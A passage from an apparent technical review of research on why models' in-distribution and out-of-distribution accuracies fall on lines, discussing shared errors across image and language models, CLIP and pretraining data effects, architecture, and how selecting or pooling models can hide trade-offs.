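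This is the best direct support for the shared-mistakes view, but the same experiment also shows the view's limit. The CLIP model fitted to ImageNet had almost no effective robustness, yet its dominance probabilities were higher than those of standard models, so a model can make unusual mistakes and still land on the line.

### Where the shared mistakes come from

Mania and Sra ended by asking whether models are similar because of the training data, the type of model or something else. The answer determines whether the shared-mistakes view is a rival to the dataset view. If some pictures are hard for anyone, every competent model will be more likely to get them wrong, and the order of difficulty is a property of the dataset. The order is a property of the model population if it comes from how people train models.

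There is some evidence that certain pictures are inherently hard. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 close-up photos of skin that every model in the study misclassified. If all the photos had been equally hard, there would have been about 0 to 3 such photos. In its subtitle, the study attributes the errors to "intrinsic ambiguity" in the images. But the test rules out only the idea that all photos are equally hard, which few people would defend. The study lists shared training data and architectures as other possible causes.

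Comparisons with people are more telling, because people don't learn from ImageNet. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same picture, and corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two observers agree no more than independent observers would, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. On silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, sixteen ImageNet networks agreed with each other more than people did. Between networks and people, κ was close to zero on the line drawings and the combined pictures. So at least on these artificial images, people mostly don't share the networks' common scale of difficulty. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images for models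 trained on web-scale data, still found a gap, with κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

What gives the networks a common scale? Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with dozens of other models of nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (74% to 78%). They counted the pictures that exactly one of the two models gets right. Subtracting the difference in accuracy and halving the rest gives the dominance probability, here with ResNet-50 at 76.5%:

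| Compared with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Only one is right | Dominance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained again | Random starting weights | 8.5% | 0.04 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Architecture | 10.3% | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Architecture | 14.7% | 0.06 |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 0.06 |
| CLIP-S, classifier fitted to ImageNet | Data and objective | 16.9% | 0.08 |
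| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Data and objective | 21.4% | 0.11 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Data and objective | 23.0% | 0.11 |
| Independent errors | | 36% | 0.18 |

All the models trained only on ImageNet stay below 0.09, the ceiling that Mania and Sra found. CLIP-L and ALIGN, which learned from captioned web images, exceed it when used zero-shot, though they are still closer to ResNet-50 than independent models would be. ALIGN and ResNet-50 each get about 76% right, but their mistakes differ enough that together they reach 83.4%. The small CLIP was better at man-made objects and ResNet-50 at natural ones, so a single measure of skill can't describe both.

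The comparison can't isolate the effect of data, because ALIGN also differs from ResNet-50 in its objective and architecture and wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. A larger dataset alone may have little effect. A small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is much bigger and has about 21,000 classes, disagreed with ResNet-50 on 12.5% of the pictures, less than the transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet did. Fitting to ImageNet also seems to make a model's mistakes more like those of other ImageNet models. CLIP-L with a classifier trained on ImageNet has 85% accuracy and a dominance probability of 0.04. Part of that fall in dominance probability occurs because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but the value also drops from about 60% of what independent errors would give to about 34%.

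Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, had a cleaner test. On sketches, most of their 52 models formed one big cluster with very similar errors, whatever their architecture or training objective. They suspected shortcuts: models trained on similar pictures find the same easy cues, and a more flexible architecture doesn't prevent this. If so, the same network trained on different pictures should differ more than two different networks trained on the same ones. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four others, using κ:

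| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Shape against texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9, restricted to local features | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

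Stylized-ImageNet replaces each picture's texture with the style of a painting, so texture no longer helps identify the object. Training on it changed the errors far more than replacing ResNet-50 with VGG-16 did, except on silhouettes, where the difference was tiny. The result on stylised images is a special case, because one model had trained on pictures of that kind. A restrictive enough architecture also changes the errors. BagNet-9 can't use an object's overall shape, and it usually makes quite different mistakes from ResNet-50.

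This is good evidence that models make the same mistakes largely because of their training data. It also strengthens the doubt about the 2021 testbed, whose very different algorithms all learned from the same pictures. But the shortcut explanation has been tested on only a few networks and five kinds of altered image, and Geirhos and colleagues presented it as a starting point.

### Whether the overlap is growing

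Image classifiers' errors became more varied around 2021, when CLIP, ALIGN and similar models joined a population that had consisted almost entirely of networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Models that share their training data show less sign of this change. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten architectures on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel, and kept the training and test areas apart. The models' scores differed widely, but the average overlap between two models' misclassified pixels was 0.471, and it rose to 0.537 among the four strongest. In one run, all ten models missed the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes.

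Language models' mistakes seem to overlap more as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for these links. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

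*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 language models. It compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, so developers copying or retraining one another's models can't easily explain the result. However, both studies compare stronger and weaker models at one time and don't track how the population of models changes from year to year.

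Random choice is also too low a baseline for shared mistakes, since some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating from the other models how attractive each question's wrong answers were. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how differently each pair writes by how much a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. Shared failure stayed above chance throughout. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it was about 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that wrote least alike.

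The largest figures need the most caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and contrasted them with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. But when forecasters predict the same events, unexpected outcomes push their errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or bias.

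Most of this work also measures whether models choose the same wrong answer, which is different from dominance probability. Which wrong answer a model chooses has no effect on its accuracy, so it can't move a point on the plot. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for models that often shared wrong answers but were not perfectly ordered. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a perfectly ordered set, that figure would equal the best model's score. On about 8% of the questions, therefore, the best model was wrong and a weaker one was right, though some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

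## The view that training data decide which line a model falls on

If networks make similar mistakes largely because they learned from similar pictures, as described in the last section, models that learned from other pictures might lose more or less accuracy on the shifted data and so fall on a different line. Miller and colleagues provided an early test by adding pretrained models to their plots.

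### Pretrained models on three tasks

Pretraining makes the term "in-distribution" (ID) looser. A network may train on ImageNet first and then train further, or "fine-tune", on the task's own data. ID accuracy still means accuracy on held-out data from the task's own source, even though the network has also trained on other data.

On the iWildCam wildlife photos, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, with higher OOD scores at the same ID score. R² was 0.881 for the 66 pretrained models and 0.536 for the 63 trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggested that ImageNet has photos of its subjects from many angles, which may help when the test photos come from an unfamiliar camera. But the strength of weight decay (the penalty on large weights) during fine-tuning also seemed to affect the trend, so pretraining data can't be the whole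 explanation.

On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy both in and out of distribution, but the fine-tuned networks stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues' guess about camera angles would fit the satellite result, since satellite images are always taken from above.

Miller and colleagues found a third line when they skipped fine-tuning. CIFAR-10's ten classes also occur in ImageNet, so an ImageNet network can label CIFAR-10 pictures without training on any of them, if its choices are restricted to the relevant classes. These zero-shot networks lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. They still lost some, although people do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt versions. The researchers concluded that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10,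 and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods. On this account, both the training data and the test data affect where the line lies.

### How CLIP left the ImageNet line

The best-known model that falls off the ImageNet line is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to pick out each image's caption from among others. To classify an image zero-shot, it compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the best match.

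In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on ImageNet and seven shifted test sets. They also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features of the ImageNet training images. The table gives accuracies in percent, with one of the best earlier models for comparison.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP, classifier fitted to ImageNet | Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 |
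|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |

The 2019 formula for ImageNetV2 predicts 64.4% for a model with zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP has an effective robustness of 5.7 points. For CLIP with a classifier fitted to ImageNet, the prediction rises to 74.6% and the effective robustness falls to 1.3 points. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet lowered its accuracy on the other four shifted test sets in the table. Across all seven shifted test sets, the zero-shot models closed as much as 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift.

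Some of this advantage comes from CLIP's ability to use each test set's own class names, rather than from robust vision. Two of the seven test sets consist of video frames, with broader categories than ImageNet's. To recognise a person there, an ImageNet model has to pool its scores for a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver, while CLIP can use the word "person". Using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few test sets. This change also accounts for 2.3 of the 6.1 points that separate the two CLIP columns on ObjectNet.

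CLIP also did badly on pictures unlike its training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, below a simple linear classifier trained on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST's. CLIP's robustness therefore seems to depend on which kinds of images its web data included.

But Radford and colleagues couldn't say which feature of CLIP was responsible, because it differed from ordinary ImageNet models in the number and source of its training images, the use of captions, the training objective and the use of text prompts. It also hadn't trained on ImageNet, which raises Shi and colleagues' question of which test set should count as ID.

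### Ruling out the other explanations

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, took up these possible causes one by one.

To test the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on the captions, and the same image network on the class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

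The team then did the reverse, keeping web pictures but removing most of the language. YFCC-15M is a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photos, and CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on the photos alone with SimCLR, a method that learns to match differently altered copies of one picture. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photos whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photos and captions. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's. (The captions still supplied the labels, but only through a search for class names.)

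To test whether the training objective explained CLIP's advantage, they looked at SimCLR and two other contrastive methods, which pull matching pairs together and push others apart. Pretrained on ImageNet, all three had little or no effective robustness. The text prompts didn't explain the advantage either. In more than a hundred trials, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would.

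The evidence on dataset size is less direct. Fang and colleagues ran no new experiment and relied on earlier findings that training on a random subset of a dataset moves a model along its line but not off it. Those findings came from shrinking ordinary training sets, so by themselves they are little evidence about 400 million web images. The developers of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, offer better evidence. They noted that their models trained on 15 million images or fewer followed the same trend as OpenAI's.

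Another weakness is that the caption-trained models were not very accurate. The best one trained on the full original captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, less than half of CLIP's accuracy, so the comparison with CLIP assumes that the lines continue upwards unchanged. Even so, changing the supervision while keeping the pictures fixed gives much stronger evidence than comparing published models, and the results clearly suggest that the pictures decide which line a model falls on. Fang and colleagues also credited the greater diversity of the web images, but their experiments don't establish that, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in many other ways.

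### What happens when data sources mix

If diversity were the deciding factor, combining several web sources should help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image network on six sources: YFCC, the web collections LAION and Conceptual Captions, Reddit photos (RedCaps), stock photos from Shutterstock, and Wikipedia. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million captioned images, and they varied the amount of data and the length of training to get a range of accuracies.

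On ImageNetV2, models from all six training sources fell on the same line. On the other test sets the lines separated, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock did best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-R. The effect of the training source is therefore visible only for some pairs of test sets.

Models trained on 7.5 million images from each of YFCC and LAION fell on a line between the YFCC line and the LAION line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images instead of 15 million barely moved it. Although the mixture was more diverse than either source, models trained on it were less robust than models trained on the better source alone.

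When the team averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model, the combined model fell on the same line as models trained on a half-and-half mixture of the two datasets. Researchers can therefore estimate where models trained on a planned mixture would fall before training them.

Nguyen and colleagues also derived these patterns from a simple model of two-class data, close to Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model but with the training data as a separate ingredient. A vector gives the direction that separates the classes: θ for the training data, θ₁ for the ID test data and θ₂ for the OOD test data. The numbers ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the signal is relative to the noise in each test set. Training finds θ with some random error. In high dimensions this gives, almost exactly,

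probit(ID) = k × ρ₁ × cos(θ₁, θ)

probit(OOD) = k × ρ₂ × cos(θ₂, θ),

where k collects everything that depends on the amount of data and the training algorithm. Dividing one equation by the other removes k and leaves a line through the point for random guessing, with

slope = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)).

Suppose the two test sets are equally noisy. Training source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the ID data and 0.4 with the OOD data, while source B has 0.6 with both. Dividing the OOD cosine by the ID cosine gives slopes of 0.5 for A and 1 for B. A model with 90% ID accuracy has 73.9% OOD accuracy if it was trained on A and 90% if it was trained on B. If it was trained on an equal mixture, and the two training vectors have the same length, the slope is (0.4 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.71, and its OOD accuracy is 82%. The mixture's slope always lies between the other two because mixing averages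 the numerator and denominator separately.

This formula partly reconciles the two readings of the line. As the dataset view holds, more data or a different algorithm moves a model along the line without changing the slope. But the slope also depends on θ. If every model on a plot has the same training source, θ is constant, and the slope looks like a property of the two test sets alone. Even if the line on such a plot is perfectly straight, it doesn't show what lines other sources would produce.

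The theory assumes, though, that the error in the trained weights has no preferred direction. One algorithm can then be noisier than another, but it can't systematically favour shape over texture, for instance. The theorem therefore can't be used to test whether real algorithms leave the slope unchanged, because it assumes that they do.

### Which features of the pretraining data matter

Nguyen and colleagues' models never trained on ImageNet. When models are fine-tuned after pretraining, the source of the pretraining data has less effect on which line they fall on. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, returned to iWildCam to study which features of ImageNet move models to the higher line. They changed one feature of the pretraining data at a time, fine-tuned several kinds of network on the same 129,809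 wildlife photos, and compared the resulting lines.

The number of pretraining images mattered most. Fewer images lowered the line, but 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, still gave a clear gain over training from scratch. With 5,000, the gain almost vanished.

Finer labels helped somewhat. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered the line slightly, and merging them into 17 lowered it further. But pretraining with even five very broad classes was much better than no pretraining.

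Several features that sound important made almost no difference:

- Pretraining on ImageNet's objects was as good for robustness as pretraining on its animals, although the task was to identify animals.
- With a fixed total of 60,000 images, having four times as many classes was no better than having four times as many images per class.
- Drawing each broad class from 4 narrower classes instead of 12 had no effect.
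- iNaturalist, a large collection of labelled plant and animal photos, gave about the same line as ImageNet.

Pretraining on artificial pictures also helped. Fractal patterns were much less useful than photos but still better than no pretraining, which counts against the idea that the gain comes only from seeing real objects from many angles. With 150,000 images from the picture generator Stable Diffusion, the line was about as high as with the same number of photos, though at a million images the generated pictures fell slightly behind.

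These results don't necessarily contradict Fang and colleagues, who had dismissed dataset size as a cause, because the experiments tested different things. The earlier subsampling studies shrank the only dataset a model learned from, so its mix of cues stayed the same, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues shrank the pretraining data but kept all the wildlife photos. A model with very little pretraining is close to one trained from scratch, so it isn't surprising that the two lines meet. The effect of size also appears to level off. Fine-tuned CLIP models lay on the same iWildCam line as models pretrained on ImageNet, whether CLIP had trained on 15 million or 400 million images.

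Models pretrained on sources as different as ImageNet, iNaturalist and CLIP's web images fall on the same line here, so not every source has its own line. But all these comparisons concern one fine-tuning task, and Ramanujan and colleagues themselves noted that pretraining doesn't create a separate line on the satellite images.

### Shifts that pretraining can help with

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) proposed a rule for when a separate line should appear. Pretraining helps when the shifted data contain something new, such as night scenes after training on daytime photos, but not when they contain only familiar things in different proportions, such as cats that are now mostly outdoors instead of indoors.

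They derived this from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Each step of training adds some combination of the training examples to the weights. If all the examples lie in a subspace W (no training photo varies in lighting, say), then no step can change the part of the weights outside W. The final weights are therefore

ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights at right angles to W),

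where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining sets the initial weights, so it affects predictions only on examples that stick out of W. A deep network has no such clean division, and there the theorem is only a guide.

The experiments mostly supported it. The team altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on each version. Effective robustness was near zero when the shift broke a link between a colour tint and the label, or changed how common each class was. Pretrained models were well above the line when the shift introduced an unseen tint or turned the pictures upside down.

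For natural shifts, they compared 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models with 78 trained from scratch on ImageNet. The largest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 points, although one model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. Some of the same models had far greater effective robustness on sketches. The team then trained a classifier to separate sketches that could pass for ImageNet pictures from those that couldn't, and found that the models' advantage was much larger on the second group.

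The rule explains why ImageNet pretraining gave no gain on CIFAR-10.2, which closely imitates CIFAR-10, but helped on images from unfamiliar wildlife cameras. It is harder to apply to satellite images, where the shift is a few more years of photos and "new" is a matter of degree. Miller and colleagues found no gain on these images from ImageNet pretraining, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some from CLIP. The results needn't conflict, because the two studies used different pretrained models.

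In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data instead. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so gender is a misleading cue for hair colour. In place of OOD accuracy, they measured accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA stayed close to the line of models trained from scratch. The same model fine-tuned on just 64 pictures of women, half of them copies edited to change only the hair colour, was well above the line and still accurate overall. Models trained from scratch on pictures of this kind also had high effective robustness, though they needed many more to become accurate. So a line can move when a misleading cue no longer helps a model fit the training data, even if the new data are few and not at all diverse.

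### A dissent about architecture

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, argued that architecture also matters. They surveyed more than 650 published models and trained more than 25 of their own on JANuS, a set of labelled and captioned pictures covering 100 ImageNet classes. In their most striking example, VOLO, a recent transformer-type model, scored 55% on sketches, while VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, scored 25%, although both had trained only on ImageNet.

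That comparison doesn't separate robustness from accuracy, because VOLO is also much more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Feuer and colleagues mainly used average accuracy over four shifted test sets, not distance from a fitted line, but they said that VOLO's gain was out of proportion to its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and that the old linear trend no longer held for every model and shift.

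Their controlled runs allow a better comparison. ID accuracy is the percentage correct on the 100 classes, and OOD accuracy is the average percentage correct across the four tests.

| Training data | ResNet-50, ID | ResNet-50, OOD | ViT-S/16, ID | ViT-S/16, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, about 1.2 million images | 95.6 | 50.5 | 94.2 | 47.4 |
| JANuS, about 1.2 million images | 90.8 | 65.5 | 82.3 | 46.4 |
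| ImageNet-21k and ImageNet | 93.9 | 53.8 | 95.7 | 54.3 |

When trained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer have similar ID accuracies, and their OOD accuracies differ by only 3 points. Training the ResNet-50 on JANuS instead lowers its ID accuracy by 5 points and raises its OOD accuracy by 15. No change of architecture in the table has a comparable effect. However, the effect isn't due only to where the pictures came from, because all the JANuS pictures are meant to show the 100 tested classes, while ImageNet's are spread over 1,000.

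One result is better evidence that architecture matters. GC-ViT, a newer transformer, was trained on the same 100-class ImageNet data as a ResNet-50 and an older transformer called DeiT. It scored 80.3% ID and 39.5% OOD, while a line through the other two models on the probit scale predicts about 34% OOD. With one run of each model, this is only suggestive, but if it holds up, it would contradict a strict version of the data view.

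### The same pattern in language models

The broadest test of the data view is *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints of language models using loss instead of accuracy. A model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the text that comes next or, on a test question, to the correct answer. Loss is informative even for weak models. One model in the study never beat random guessing on a hard science test, but its loss on that test still fell smoothly.

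For models with the same training data, the losses on two datasets x and y followed what the team called a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that such a model could reach on the two datasets with unlimited size and data, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Subtracting E_x and E_y from the losses makes the curve a straight line with slope κ on logarithmic axes. This line is the counterpart of the accuracy line, though it fitted less well for some models early in training.

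The team trained models of two very different designs. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and carries a running summary. The training texts were FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (a broader web collection) and a version of The Pile without copyrighted material. The team also added published models. They then changed one factor at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte:

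| Factor changed | Area from the baseline curve |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length (how much text the model reads at once) | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer (how the text is cut into units) | 0.01 |

An area of 0.22 over a range of 2 means the curves were about 0.11 bits per byte apart on average. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

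Individual models show the effect more concretely. Each had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Validation loss is averaged over five collections of general text, and test loss over five sets of questions.

| Training text | Model | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
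| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Two Mamba models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, are almost equal on general text but 0.87 apart on the questions. With the training text fixed, Mamba and Llama differ by at most 0.16. About two thirds of the 0.87 comes from one test, MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the C4 model was slightly better. As with the six image sources, the effect of the training data depends heavily on the test.

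One result doesn't fit this view, because some published models stood clearly apart from the team's own despite having the same architecture and training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that the published models use weight tying, which means that they represent a word with the same numbers when reading it and when predicting it. They suspected that this caused the difference but didn't test it. If they were right, a small design choice can move the curve.

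The range of models was also limited. The team's own models had at most about 420 million parameters and 8.4 billion training tokens. The published ones went up to 20 billion parameters, but nearly all of those had trained on The Pile, so they provide little evidence of how data matter at that size. Every model learned by ordinary next-word prediction with common optimizer settings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues thought it hard to argue that another architecture would change the results much. That seems too confident, since they also cited a 2024 study in which gradually adding layers during training markedly changed how well next-word prediction translated into accuracy on tests.

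## The view that narrow selection of models hides other patterns

Nearly all the models in the plots so far were trained in the ordinary way, and the plots may look tidy because they leave out models that don't fit the trend. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued that this had happened in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and extended the argument in a 2023 revision. They were looking for inverse correlations, in which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

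ID and OOD accuracy can be inversely correlated. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the ID photos, and the other way round in the OOD photos. The more a model relies on the background, the higher its ID accuracy and the lower its OOD accuracy. Earlier studies had almost never found this pattern, and one explanation was that real test sets contain only mild shifts. Teney and colleagues thought the choice of models was also a reason.

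### A thousand retrained classifiers

Teney and colleagues worked mainly with Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour-detection data on which Miller and colleagues had found a poor linear fit. The dataset's makers had already trained ten copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on these data, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Teney and colleagues froze all but the last layer of each network. That layer is a linear classifier, which uses the features computed by the rest of the network to predict tumour or no tumour. They retrained it from a random start with ten seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordinary models.

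OOD accuracy differed greatly between networks with similar ID accuracy. Within one network, it varied little with the retraining seed but more with the number of epochs. In nearly all ten networks, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy as the number of epochs varied.

The effect is small, though. Close-up plots for a second unfamiliar hospital cover only about two percentage points on each axis. The 1,000 models also provide much less evidence than 1,000 separately trained networks would, because models built on the same network share its features. The best evidence for the pattern is that it recurs across networks. If rising and falling patterns were equally likely, at least nine of the ten networks would show a falling pattern only about 1% of the time. But all ten networks were tested on the same few slides, so a quirk of those slides could affect them all.

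### Training classifiers to rely on different features

To get a wider range of models, the team used a diversification method. Training data often contain several cues that predict the labels equally well, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, explain, and these methods look for several models that rely on different cues. In this case, 24 linear classifiers trained side by side on the same frozen features, with the loss

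L = L_classification + λ × L_diversity,

L_diversity = Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇ₕgᵢ(h) · ∇ₕgⱼ(h).

The first term sums the usual penalty for wrong answers over the 24 classifiers. In the second, h is the list of features that the frozen network computes for a training image x, and gᵢ(h) is the score that classifier i gives to the class it scores highest. The gradient ∇ₕgᵢ(h) lists how much this score would change if each feature rose slightly, so it shows which features the classifier relies on. The dot product of two gradients is large if the two classifiers rely on the same features in the same way. With three features, gradients of (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) have a dot product of 0.8, while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a dot product of 0. The loss sums these dot products over all pairs of classifiers and all training images, and λ sets the weight of this sum relative to the first term.

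Suppose the frozen features include both the shape of the cells and the colour of the stain. Ordinary training finds the mix of the two that fits the ID data best. The diversity term pushes some of the 24 classifiers towards other mixes, even if they then make more mistakes on ID data.

The resulting 24,000 models covered a much wider range of accuracies, and the inverse pattern became obvious. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. Some of the new models had higher OOD accuracy and lower ID accuracy than the ordinary models. For some networks the pattern was still hard to see, because even this method left large parts of the plot empty.

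Teney and colleagues chose 24 copies and a λ of 10 because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies. This is a sensible way to explore what is possible, but we can't infer how common such models are from the number of points in any part of the plot.

### How pooling hides the trade-off

Teney and colleagues made the decisive demonstration without training any new models. From the 1,000 ordinary models, they kept only those retrained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The trade-off disappeared, and the remaining 100 points formed a vertical streak, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies, similar to one that Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2022.

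An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that ID and OOD accuracy are perfectly inversely correlated within every network, and each extra point of ID accuracy comes with a drop of exactly two points in OOD accuracy. ID accuracy has the same average in every network and a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each, while the networks' average OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. When all the models are plotted together, the correlation is only −0.12, and ID accuracy accounts for less than 2% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Fixing the number of epochs then removes most of the variation that produced the trade-off.

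The same trained models can support different conclusions, depending on which of them a researcher plots and whether the plot separates the networks. This is a problem for anyone who treats the absence of a visible trade-off as evidence that none exists.

However, the pooled plot showed a vertical streak rather than a rising line. The experiment shows that narrow selection can hide a trade-off, but not that it produces accuracy-on-the-line. The CIFAR-10 lines would be hard to explain this way, since they held even when Miller and colleagues plotted ResNets after every epoch. The Camelyon17 results from the same study fit the selection view better, because choosing checkpoints by ID accuracy made that plot look more linear.

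### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then tested five other datasets, which they had picked without knowing what patterns to expect. They trained the models without a diversity loss, using ordinary training or well-known variants such as rebalancing the classes or training on blends of examples. They used ten seeds per method for most of the datasets and plotted every epoch.

| Task | Shift | OOD measure | Pattern |
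|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting preprint abstracts into 172 categories | Different time period | Accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| Telling two classes of bird apart (Waterbirds) | Link between bird and background reversed | Accuracy on the worst group | Clear trade-off |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Groups defined by topic and label | Accuracy on the worst group | Trade-off after full fine-tuning, minimal if only the last layer trains |
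| Classifying yearbook portraits as male or female | Different time period | Average accuracy and accuracy on the worst five-year period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
| Predicting hospital readmission | Different time period | A score for ranking patients by risk | Mostly rising |

The team counted the first four as cases of inverse correlation. The preprint abstracts are the best evidence, because the data are real, the OOD measure is ordinary accuracy, and both accuracies vary by about ten points. The trade-off appeared within single methods as well as between them. Part of the difference between methods may arise simply because some of them correct for changes in how common each category is, which helps with one mix of categories but hurts with another.

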